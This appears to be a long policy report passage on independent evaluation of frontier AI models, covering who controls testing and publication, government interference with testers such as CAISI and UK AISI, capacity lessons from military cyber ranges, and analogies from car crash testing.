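Other failures may not be public. According to Booth, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face but did so anyway, which led Anthropic to look for similar incidents of its own.

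## Who decides what is tested and what is published

OpenAI was free to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face. An outside tester that makes a similar discovery may not be free to disclose it, because its access, funding or contract may depend on someone who wants the result kept quiet. A tester is independent to the extent that it can choose its tests, run and repeat them, publish what it finds, and keep working after a result offends a developer or government.

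A tester can have some of these powers without the others. A university team may be allowed to publish anything but unable to repeat a test once its free computing credits run out. A contractor may have plenty of computing power, but its contract may let the client withhold the report.

### Control over design and control over infrastructure

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) presents a framework for working out who holds these powers, called PAAI for power, access, adequacy and independence. It covers who controls a test, on what terms testers get the resources they need, whether the test is good enough for its purpose, and whether the testers could continue without anyone else's approval.

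The framework divides power into two parts. Design authority is control over what counts as harm, which tasks the model attempts and how testers score the answers. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and access to the model. Adan and colleagues applied this distinction to twelve African projects from November 2022 to December 2025, which they selected from more than 200 candidate sources:

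| Arrangement | Who designed the test | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, wholly or partly | Others | 4 | None or minimal in two, not assessed in two |
| Dependent innovation | African team | Others, or none needed | 5 | Partial in three; two produced only a critique or review |
| Constrained independence | African team | African team, at least in part | 3 | High in two, partial in one |
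| Execution without design | Others | The tester | 0 | – |

Uhura is an example of dependent innovation. For this project, Masakhane, an African research community, translated two English tests into six African languages and ran them on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI. The team published its results, but it could see only the models' inputs and outputs, and the companies could have ended its access to the models at any time.

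Some projects would have depended on outside researchers even with more computing power. In one study, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a model that researchers in Barcelona designed, trained and analysed. The work needed only one consumer-grade graphics card, and donated hardware would not have given the hospitals a role in the design or analysis.

Two projects reached high independence. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied speech recognition with a Hewlett Foundation grant that paid for about 20 hours on powerful chips. South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of labelled tweets for testing how well models recognise sentiment. They used their own computers and paid for cloud services. Both teams controlled the design and the infrastructure, while teams that controlled only the design reached partial independence at most.

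Part of this result follows from the definitions. Adan and colleagues define independence to include the ability to run and repeat tests, so a team without infrastructure could hardly have scored well on it. They also treat a foundation's grant as money the team controls, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the project. With twelve cases, they describe a pattern and make no statistical claim.

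The two most independent teams also did not need a company's permission to continue, because Sunbird trained its own models and the SAfriSenti team adapted existing ones. Testers of a closed frontier model lack this advantage. However much money and computing power they have, the developer controls the most important piece of infrastructure, the model itself.

### Who ran the joint exercises

Adan and colleagues then examined the three joint exercises of the international network of government institutes. If poverty alone explained who lacked control, the richer members should all have both designed and run tests. The published reports show a less even division of work:

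| Recorded role | Institutes |
|---|---|
| Led at least part of an exercise and ran models | Singapore and the UK (in all three exercises), Japan and the US (in one each) |
| Designed new parts and ran models, but did not lead | Australia (both in two exercises), France (designed parts in two, ran models in one), Korea (both in one) |
| Ran models, but designed no new parts | EU AI Office (in one exercise) |
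| Designed new parts, but ran no models | Kenya (in one exercise) |
| Neither designed new parts nor ran models | Canada |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises, from checking and analysing answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore then ran those tasks on its own platform and scored the results under its own framework. The reports do not record Kenya running a model or having a right to repeat the tests later.

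Canada, a rich country, was in a similar position. It translated prompts and analysed results in Cantonese and Farsi, but the reports do not record it running models either. Only the EU's AI Office ran tests without designing any, using cybersecurity tests that others had written.

This division of work may have affected quality. In the third exercise, the automated graders disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had little control over the graders, and India had no institute in the network. The people most able to notice the errors could not change the scoring, though the records cannot show that more control would have prevented the errors.

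Adan and colleagues worked from published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's, so some roles may have gone unreported. Canada and Kenya may also have agreed to specialise to save money. Two of the exercises are also among the African projects, so the second analysis is not a fully independent check on the first.

The paper recommends that each participant lead at least one group of tasks, get direct access to the model, and be free to publish separately and reuse the tools afterwards. This would cost more than letting Singapore or the UK run everything. But if members only supply questions to one institute, the federation works much like a central facility with foreign advisers, and it would lose most of its tests if that institute withdrew.

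### Access on the developer's terms

Many outside researchers get access through company programmes that provide free credits. Adan and colleagues reviewed the programmes that the African projects had used. None offered long-term access that renewed automatically, and none of the commercial ones disclosed its rules on what researchers could publish. The Lacuna Fund, which gives grants for datasets, instead required recipients to make their data and results public.

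Undisclosed rules do not prove that companies suppress findings. Uhura, for example, was published. But researchers who need a company's credits for their next project have a reason to avoid offending it, even if the company never complains. Researchers may also lose access or face legal threats for probing a model too aggressively. Some have therefore called for a "safe harbour" to protect people who test models in good faith.

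Confidential contracts can hide who paid for a test as well as its results. Epoch AI, for example, needed OpenAI's permission to disclose who had paid for FrontierMath. Such contracts can also distort the public record even when every published report is accurate. Suppose a tester assesses 20 models and finds serious faults in five of them, but the developers block three of the five unfavourable reports. The public then sees 17 reports, two of them unfavourable, which suggests that about 12% of the models have serious faults when the true rate is 25%.

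Testers can prevent developers from suppressing unfavorable findings by settling the terms of publication before anyone knows the results. The terms could give the developer a fixed period to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but no power to block the main finding. The tester could also publish a list of all the assessments it has started, so that readers would notice a missing report.

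Government testers don't depend on a developer's money, but they still need access to its models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. Parliament would have to pass a law to change this. The European code of practice requires its signatories to use outside evaluators, but its exceptions let developers rely on their own tests in some cases.

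### The reported halt to CAISI's reports

A government can also stop its own testers from publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a Wall Street Journal report from June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Journal's unnamed sources said officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order.

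Members of both parties objected. On June 30, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with CAISI. He argued mainly that published tests help American researchers and companies, including those trying to avoid unsafe Chinese models.

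In August, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked the commerce secretary why officials had blocked the reports and why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies (Khanna, 2026). CAISI's leadership was also unstable. One director left after four days in April, and his successor resigned in July after about three months.

The halt was not complete. CAISI (2026) finished an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 8 and published its main findings, including that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Later that month, the centre also published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Khanna complained that the centre's recent reports on Chinese models left out findings about propaganda and censorship, a subject the administration's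 own AI plan had directed it to research.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the centre had been renamed CAISSI and had stopped publishing its research. It still works on methods in public, and on November 24 it asked for comments on a draft document about measuring uplift, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI.) Draft guidance helps other testers, but it does not show how a particular model performed.

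These facts are consistent with a restriction that fell mainly on findings about American models, but they do not prove it. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre from the Associated Press, which wrote the ABC News story. If officials publish mainly unfavourable results about foreign models, readers will get the same kind of distorted record as from a developer that blocks reports on its own models.

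In October the administration also planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). An official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might change or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

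Both predictions could come true. A larger budget would let the centre run and repeat more tests, while closer supervision could give it less say in which results to publish.

### The dispute over British access

UK AISI has its own staff, money and test ranges, but in September 2026 it temporarily lost early access to American models at the US government's request. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them.

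In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) quotes the reason a senior US official gave Politico: "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Kelly adds that Anthropic had declined earlier that month to submit another model to UK AISI.

UK AISI regained access after 17 days, when the administration reversed its request, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The interruption implies that the companies had complied with the request. Neither company immediately commented on the reversal, according to The Straits Times. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, a few days before its launch, so OpenAI was again sharing models early.

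The American request concerned only the order of testing, but it could keep UK AISI from testing a model before release. UK AISI often gets a model only days before release, and its standard round of testing takes one to two weeks. If American agencies go first and finish shortly before the launch, the British institute has no time left. It can still test the public version afterwards, but too late for its findings to affect the release.

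A British law requiring access would only partly help. It could oblige companies that sell AI in Britain to provide their models for testing, but an American company might then face conflicting demands from two governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI should also do work that does not need early access, such as supporting British testing firms, setting requirements for testers of critical infrastructure and studying how to verify claims about AI. This would make the institute less vulnerable to another dispute, but the British government would still need early access to learn what an unreleased model can do.

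### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security help develop the classified cyber benchmark, and the NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists argues that experts outside the process cannot catch a mistake. If all three agencies accept a faulty scoring rule, the director will apply it to every model and no outsider will see that it is wrong.

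In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Even some of a model's developers may lack the clearance to learn why it met the threshold. By contrast, when the government approves drugs or regulates car safety, it publishes criteria and keeps records that courts and outside experts can eventually examine. Hickok also doubts that an American intelligence agency's assessment will lead foreign governments to trust a model.

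Because the framework is unpublished, a developer that was not briefed may have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The same office had asked developers to withhold models from UK AISI, and its head was due to supervise the officials moving from CAISI.

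### What needs to stay secret

There are good reasons to classify parts of a test. Hickok accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also stops developers from training on the questions. A test that draws on intelligence about real attackers could expose the agency's sources if it became public.

These reasons apply mainly to the questions, the attack methods and the detailed logs. NIST has published the results of its face recognition tests for years without releasing the photographs, and UK AISI published the success rates, costs and limits of its Zero Energy tests. The NSA could similarly disclose how many models it had assessed, how often it repeated each test and how a developer could challenge a decision.

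Some results may need more protection, because thieves could learn which weights were worth stealing if the agency announced that a model had crossed a secret threshold. But OpenAI publicly rates both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber risk, so this concern doesn't always rule out publication. Where publication would help an attacker, the agency could delay it until the developer had improved its security, and show the full result to members of Congress with clearance in the meantime.

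Federally funded research centres could check a secret benchmark without publishing it. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint these centres as assessors, and compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the programme in which outside assessors examine cloud services before the government approves them. The Federation accepts that another layer of review would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts.

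Those contracts keep the centres independent of AI developers but make them dependent on the Defense Department, which contains the NSA. The federation presents the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. They probably are one for technical work, but they are a weakness if a centre has to tell its main customer that the benchmark is wrong. The check would be stronger if a centre could send its disagreements directly to Congress, or if the Government Accountability Office chose some of the assessments it repeats.

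The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who receive covered models early. Without published criteria, a rejected company cannot tell whether it failed a security requirement or lacked the right contacts. Publishing them would reveal nothing about the benchmark's questions.

### Whom the tester depends on

Moving a test out of the company removes one obvious conflict of interest, since the people who run the test no longer work for the developer. It also makes the tester depend on others for the model, the money and permission to continue:

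| Tester | Who supplies the model | Who pays | Who could stop its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| University team on free credits | The developer | Partly the developer | The developer |
| Private contractor | The developer | Often the developer | The developer |
| UK AISI | The developer, by agreement | The British government | The developer, the British government or, for early access to American models, the US government |
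| CAISSI | The developer, by agreement | The US government | The developer or the US government |
| Federally funded research centre, as proposed | The developer, through the government | Mainly the Defense Department | The developer or the Defense Department |
| Team testing an open-weight model on its own computers | Nobody, once it has a copy | Its university or a grant | Its funder |

A team testing an open-weight model comes closest to full independence. It can repeat a test the developer dislikes as often as its budget allows, and the developer cannot take the model back. But the team gets the model only after the developer releases it, so its results cannot prevent that release. Teams also cannot test closed models this way, and those include most of the strongest models.

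A tester of closed models is safer if different organisations provide its access and funding, and neither can withdraw support because of a bad result. A law could guarantee access, and a multi-year grant could pay the staff through a dispute. These protections would not guarantee good tests, but a developer or minister who disliked a finding would have to answer it in public instead of cutting off the tester.

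Having testers in several countries adds only limited protection, since a single request from the US government interrupted the British institute's access. Two testers with separate governments and budgets can still lose access to the same model at the same time.

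## Whether one facility can keep up: the record of military test ranges

A tester with money, legal access and freedom to publish still needs time with the model. Some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often share one API connection, and the developer caps how much they can use it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these limits exist because developers provide access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side".

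Adding testers does not increase the capacity of a connection they share. Suppose the connection carries 1 million tokens a minute and each attempt at a long task uses 100 million. One tester could make 12 attempts in 20 hours. Ten testers making 12 attempts each would need more than eight days, and the model might be on sale before they finished.

Computing costs are also rising. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports costs for three frontier models working as coding agents. One pass through SWE-bench Verified, among the cheaper tests per task, costs several hundred dollars. One pass through a related test that includes images costs over $2,200 with the most expensive model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. In another project, the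 cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of 33 depending on how the agent was set up, so whether a tester can afford an evaluation can depend on the setup.

Many university groups cannot afford to spend these sums on frequent testing, but a government can. CAISSI's $10 million a year would pay for the leaderboard's runs 250 times. Skilled work is harder to buy than test runs. At the median price, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on UK AISI's Zero Energy range cost about $2,000, but the range took five months to build.

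A single facility could make good use of scarce experts, but it could also delay testing for every model. The US armed forces already share their most expensive test facilities, and several reviews have examined whether those facilities keep up with demand.

### Why the armed forces share ranges

Some resources for weapons tests are too large or expensive to duplicate. A hypersonic missile needs a long corridor of land or sea to fly over, and each test destroys the missile. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, from the Pentagon office that oversees testing under realistic combat conditions (DOT&E), warns that the newest weapons already need far more airspace than the ranges have.

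Instruments are another shared cost. Two ships, the Pacific Tracker and the Pacific Collector, collect data on missile flights, and both are near the end of their working lives. DOT&E reports that $530 million for fiscal year 2025 will replace one of them but pay only part of the cost of replacing the other. Ranges also need equipment that simulates threats, such as an enemy's radars and jammers. Few weapons programmes could justify buying all this for their own tests.

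The U.S. Department of Defense has 23 major test bases, with about $4 billion in funding, according to the National Academies' *Necessary DoD Range Capabilities to Ensure Operational Superiority of U.S. Defense Systems* (2021). The Army, Navy and Air Force run their own bases. A central office, the Test Resource Management Center, reviews their testing budgets and invests about $500 million a year in new equipment, partly to keep the services from buying the same thing twice.

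Customers pay some of the direct costs of their tests, but the law stops the major bases from charging most customers for overheads. A programme that had to pay the full cost would have more reason to skip a test. The National Academies wanted any new funding system to reduce that incentive. AI developers would have the same incentive if a testing facility depended on their fees.

### How the National Cyber Range works

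The nearest military equivalent to an AI test range is the National Cyber Range, an isolated facility in Orlando, Florida, where the US Department of Defense tests equipment and trains people against cyberattacks. DARPA, the department's research agency, developed it, and the Test Resource Management Center took it over in October 2012.

The Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range* describes how an event works:

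1. The customer meets the range's test directors and technical specialists to agree on what the event should cover and what equipment it needs. The range then schedules it.
2. Staff set aside part of the range's computers and build the agreed network on them. The customer can plug in its own equipment without showing how it works.
3. The event begins. Customers can take part on site or over a secure link, and can use real malware because the network is isolated.
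4. Sensors collect the data the customer asked for, and the customer receives a report.
5. Staff wipe every machine so that no trace of the network or the data remains. The next customer can then use the same machines at a different level of secrecy.

The customer owns the data, and the range shares it only if the customer asks or agrees. That suits a weapons programme that wants to find its own weaknesses in private. In AI testing, a developer that booked the range could keep a bad result to itself, but if a government agency ordered the test, the agency would decide what to release.

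The final wipe protects each customer's secrets from the next customer, but anyone who wants to repeat the test must have kept the full specification and must build the network again.

### The 2015 audit

In December 2015, the Defense Department's inspector general concluded that the National Cyber Range and three other cyber ranges did not have the capacity to meet growing demand (DoD OIG, 2015).

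Much of the growth came from training. The department was forming 133 cyber teams, and each had to complete a large joint exercise to qualify and another every year to stay qualified. Military planners expected 133 exercises a year by fiscal year 2017, 71% more than in 2013. Weapons programmes also needed more tests because new rules required them to start looking for security flaws earlier. Staff at the National Cyber Range expected demand to exceed their capacity in 2015, and significantly so in 2016. The department had already budgeted an extra $172.3 million for the four ranges over five years.

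Computers were only part of the problem. Planning a major exercise usually took 8 to 12 months, and a complex one could take 18. The ranges and their largest customer, US Cyber Command, had also failed to agree on what the ranges should provide. Cyber Command sent a draft list of its needs on June 5, 2014, and asked for comments by June 11, but only one of the four ranges replied in time. The group that coordinated the ranges had no full plan for deciding whose event came first.

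The group's chairman disputed the finding, writing that the ranges had met every request and that "no one has been turned away". The inspector general agreed that the ranges had met Cyber Command's needs for its joint exercises from 2012 to 2014. The audit is therefore evidence that officials expected a shortage, but not that the ranges had refused any tests. A count of refusals, however, leaves out customers who waited, settled for a smaller event or never asked. The chairman himself complained that nobody had funded the ranges' agreed needs for 2016 and 2017.

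The forecast for the National Cyber Range was broadly right. In fiscal year 2016 it ran 58 events and operated at 125% of its originally planned capacity, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017). Training took up 53% of the available capacity, leaving less than half for testing and other uses. The range paused work in the last quarter to replace ageing computers. Its budget was $19.7 million, or about $340,000 per event, excluding any spending by customers.

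### Old equipment and late planning

In 2021 the National Academies reviewed the department's test ranges as a whole and found wider problems. Many of the ranges date from the 1950s and have outdated equipment that is expensive to maintain. Point Mugu, a naval air station in California, spent nearly a third of its investment and modernisation budget on maintaining what it already had.

The way the department pays for improvements makes this worse. Ranges mostly get new equipment when a particular weapons programme needs it, based on predictions three to five years ahead. Discussions about testing often start late in a weapon's development, which may leave a range little time to buy equipment it lacks. Nobody has a strong reason to pay for equipment that many programmes might need in 10 or 15 years. The review recommended that planners consider the ranges' limits while still deciding what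 a weapon should do.

A shared testing tool that is finished late can delay the system it is meant to test. The Defense Department built the Joint Simulation Environment to test the F-35 fighter against simulated enemies. The simulator took longer than planned, which delayed the aircraft's operational testing and the decision to start full production. Other programmes could have used its models of enemy weapons, but a National Academies committee found no clear way for them to get access. The committee also thought that more simulation was unlikely to reduce demand for physical ranges, because advanced weapons need testing in so many situations.

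AI testers may find the same. Cheaper test environments will let them run more tests, but the number of things worth testing grows with the models' abilities.

### From one cyber range to several

The department responded to the shortage of cyber testing by copying the National Cyber Range. U.S. Army PEO STRI's *Performance Work Statement (PWS) for National Cyber Range Complex (NCRC)* (2017), a draft contract from May of that year, listed five tentative sites in Florida, South Carolina and Maryland. A secure network would link the sites so they could combine for very large events.

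| | About 2015 | After the 2016 upgrade | Plan of May 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Events at the same time | 4 | 8 | Up to 8 at each site, or 40 in all |
| Largest simulated network | 40,000 nodes | About 250,000 nodes | – |

The sites were meant to stay alike, so under the draft contract a single board would approve design changes at every site, and contractors would need its permission to use proprietary or highly unusual technology. Similar sites make it easier to move an event from one to another, and the department can upgrade one site while the others keep working. But a flaw in the common design could affect all of them.

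Expansion has taken a long time. According to HigherGov's *Joint Mission Environment Test Capability (JMETC)*, plans for fiscal years 2025 and 2026 still included bringing the navy's sites at Charleston and Patuxent River into full operation and the site at Eglin Air Force Base into initial operation. The programme that pays for the complex and a wider network of test sites requested $210.9 million for 2026, more than five times its 2016 budget.

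The complex is spread over several places but is still centralized, because it remains under one management. The Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range Complex* describes several facilities that the centre operates over a shared network, and Eglin Air Force Base's *Test Resource Management Center National Cyber Range Complex Eglin Site* adds that people and equipment elsewhere can join an event remotely.

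Other parts of the department are also short of test space. In 2026 the army opened some of its ranges to companies without a government contract, but ExecutiveGov reports that capacity is limited and a request does not guarantee a site or date. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed letting the Test Resource Management Center set up regional test hubs.

Central control also means that a single decision can reduce testing capacity. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from 94 to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. DOT&E oversees tests and does not run the ranges, so the order did not close any of them. But the office later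 said it would study which skills the testing workforce now lacked, and that the department needed more trained people to play the attacker in cyber tests.

### What AI testers can copy

A simulated network is much easier to duplicate than a missile range. Once a team has designed one, other testers can run many copies at once on rented computers. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard cut its testing time from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines. The National Cyber Range's tools also cut the time needed for an event from weeks or months to hours or days, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The argument that persuaded the armed forces to share land and ships is therefore weak for the software part of an AI test.

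The argument is stronger for secure computing and for people. A classified test needs approved buildings, isolated machines and staff with clearance, and a second site must duplicate all of them. Experts have to design the test, read the transcripts and work out why a run failed. They cannot do this for two models at once, and a new testing organization usually hires them away from an existing one. Time before release is even scarcer, because testers cannot get more of it by spending more if the developer has fixed the launch date.

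The military's planning times probably overstate the problem for AI. Each weapons programme uses different equipment and needs its own network, whereas one range can serve every frontier model with few changes. A facility that tested ten or twenty models a year would run fewer events than the National Cyber Range did in 2016. But models change much faster than weapons. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a test that took 18 months to plan would be ready several generations too late.

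Earlier access would help, as it would for weapons, because testing during training would give outsiders more time with each model. But they would also have more versions to test, so the total load might rise.

### How long a model would wait

A facility can have enough capacity on average and still keep its customers waiting. Suppose that one team tests one model at a time, in order of arrival. Models arrive at random, and the tests vary randomly in length. If the team is busy for a share u of its time, the standard formula for such a queue is:

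average wait = average test length × u / (1 − u)

At 80% use, the average wait before a test begins is 0.8 / 0.2, or four, times the length of an average test. At 90%, it is nine times. If tests take two weeks on average, the average wait is eight weeks at 80% use and 18 weeks at 90%. The wait grows so fast because a busy team has little spare time to clear the backlog when several models arrive together.

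| Share of time in use | One team | One team, all tests equally long | Five teams with one shared queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 19 | 9.5 | 3.5 |

The figures are average waits, in multiples of the average test length. In the last column, five times as many models arrive, and each goes to the first free team.

Developers know roughly when they will finish a model and could book ahead, which would make the queue shorter than if models arrived at random. But launches also bunch together, which makes waits longer. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both released new models on September 22, 2026.

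A developer that hands over a model a few days before launch will not wait several weeks for a test, and will release the model untested or with only a quick check. To keep the average wait to half the length of a test, a single team would have to be free two-thirds of the time. The staff could use that time to build harder ranges or retest older models, as long as they could drop this work when a new model arrived. A finance ministry that judged the facility by how busy it was would push it to leave less time free.

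The last column of the table is a good argument for pooling. With five separate testers, each 80% busy and with its own queue, models would wait four test lengths on average. One facility with five teams would cut the wait to just over half a test length with the same staff. A federation could get the same benefit from a common booking system that sent each model to the next free tester, but only if the testers had similar skills, used the same methods and received the same access from developers. The federation would also have to give up some of its checking, because each tester would have five times as many models to test if all five examined every model to see whether their results agreed.

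## What car crash tests show about makers, regulators and outside testers

American carmakers test their own cars and certify that the cars meet federal safety standards. They can sell a new model without waiting for a government test. A regulator then checks a sample, and independent organisations publish ratings that compare cars.

### Who checks a car, and when

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, writes the standards but does not approve cars. Makers certify their own vehicles and must by law take "reasonable care" in doing so, according to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026).

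NHTSA has run its own checks since 1968. Each year its compliance office selects vehicles at random, buys them from dealers and pays independent laboratories to test them, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*. If a car fails, the maker can examine it, review the calibration of the instruments and question the laboratory's staff. The agency can then press for a recall. If the maker refuses, the agency holds a public hearing before making a final decision. Makers can read the laboratories' test procedures in advance, but these may be less severe than the standard, so a car designed only to pass them could still break the law.

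In Europe, a government authority has to approve a model before it goes on sale. In the United States, makers certify their own cars, which The Intercooler's *Homologation part two* compares to letting drivers judge whether they are sober enough to drive. The comparison is a little unfair, since NHTSA buys some cars and spot-checks them.

Both systems set minimum requirements, and ratings reward makers for exceeding them. NHTSA started its ratings programme in the late 1970s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, followed in 1995, and the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) published its first results in 1997. NHTSA crashed cars across the full width of the front, which puts most stress on seat belts and airbags. To fill gaps in the government's tests, IIHS chose crashes that hit only part of the front and put more stress on the car's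 structure (IIHS (2025)).

| Who acts | When | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| The maker, in the US | Before sale | Whether the car meets federal standards |
| An approval authority, in Europe | Before sale | Whether the model can go on sale |
| NHTSA's compliance office | After sales begin, on a sample | Whether to pursue a recall |
| NHTSA, IIHS and Euro NCAP, as raters | Usually around or after launch | How the car compares with others |

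### Where the test car comes from

A maker that supplied its own test car could add a few welds or fit a better airbag. IIHS therefore buys its test cars from dealers, as an ordinary customer would, according to its *About our tests*.

Euro NCAP often wants a rating ready at launch, when dealers may have no cars to sell. Its *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) therefore requires test cars to be selected at random from normal production. Euro NCAP also publishes the software version each test car was running. If testers find a prototype part, they repeat the test at the maker's expense. For that maker's next two models, Euro NCAP then takes the test cars from places such as dealers' stock or the factory, at least a month after the first customers get theirs.

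Makers often pay for these tests, but paying gives them little control. Euro NCAP, which the May 2026 proposal for jointly funded AI testers cites as a precedent, uses the same procedure whoever pays. It makes the final choice of laboratory, and no laboratory can test the same make more than three times in a row. If a model still has no rating six months after the first cars reach the road, one of Euro NCAP's member organisations can pay for the test instead, so a maker cannot avoid a rating by delaying.

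A maker whose car does unexpectedly badly can ask for a second test, and the new result replaces the old one. The maker must first find the cause and show that its solution is robust. It must also agree a schedule for changing its production line and arrange to update the cars it has already built. These conditions make a retest different from an AI developer trying several versions of a model and publishing the best score, because the carmaker's better score should come to describe the cars on the road.

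IIHS also accepts some results from makers' own crash tests, under conditions set out in its *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024). A company with an established record can submit film and sensor data for several kinds of test, but a newcomer can do so only for a crash on the passenger's side, and only after IIHS has tested the driver's side and rated it good. An AI institute could similarly save time by accepting routine results from developers whose earlier results it had reproduced. It should keep the data, though. IIHS destroys the detailed records once it has settled a rating, which protects makers' secrets but prevents anyone from checking the decision later.

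### From hostility to competition

Euro NCAP's first tests covered seven small cars. The Ford Fiesta did best, with three stars out of four. The Rover 100 got one star, and Rover stopped selling it a few months later, according to The AA's *Euro NCAP*. Carmakers attacked the tests and said no car could earn four stars. Five months later the Volvo S40 earned four stars, the only one of 13 family cars in its group to do so (Euro NCAP, 1997).

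Makers then began to compete on safety. Renault was disappointed with three stars for its Laguna and made safety a priority in later models, according to Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*. In 2001 a new Laguna became the first car to earn five stars, and Renault advertised its ratings. About 90% of new cars sold today have a valid rating, according to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*.

Pedestrians benefited much less. In the first tests, no car scored more than two points for protecting them, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. About a decade later, the European Commission reported that only one car had ever earned four stars for pedestrian protection and that fewer than 7% had earned three. The Commission called the industry's response "very poor" and expected improvement only when new legislation took effect.

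Car buyers have more reason to pay for their own safety than for a stranger's. Public ratings of AI models would have the same problem. A company choosing a model cares whether it leaks the company's data, but if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the people at risk are not the developer's customers. Ratings alone are therefore unlikely to make developers compete on preventing that kind of harm.

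### Seven small SUVs

Critics accuse carmakers of designing for the test. What Car?'s *What is Euro NCAP and how does it work?* reports Euro NCAP's reply that they should, because the tests cover the most important ways of preventing death and serious injury. An IIHS experiment shows where this reply holds and where it fails.

In 2012 IIHS introduced the small overlap test, in which the outer quarter of a car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. The barrier largely misses the car's main energy-absorbing structure. About 10% of the first vehicles tested were rated good and 40% poor. Over the next four years, 13 makers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

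IIHS engineers then took seven small SUVs with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the results:

| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side | What happened on the passenger's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable | Same structural performance, but the driver dummy's head slid between the airbags |
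| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; the door's hinge pillar tore off |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

Intrusion is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit. Only one model earned a good rating on both sides, which somewhat overstates the difference between the sides. Three of the seven had similar structures on both sides, and normal variation between tests could explain the small gaps for the Tucson and the CR-V. The other four were clearly weaker on the side nobody had been testing. Two of those four looked symmetrical even with their bumper covers off, so only a crash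 could reveal the weakness.

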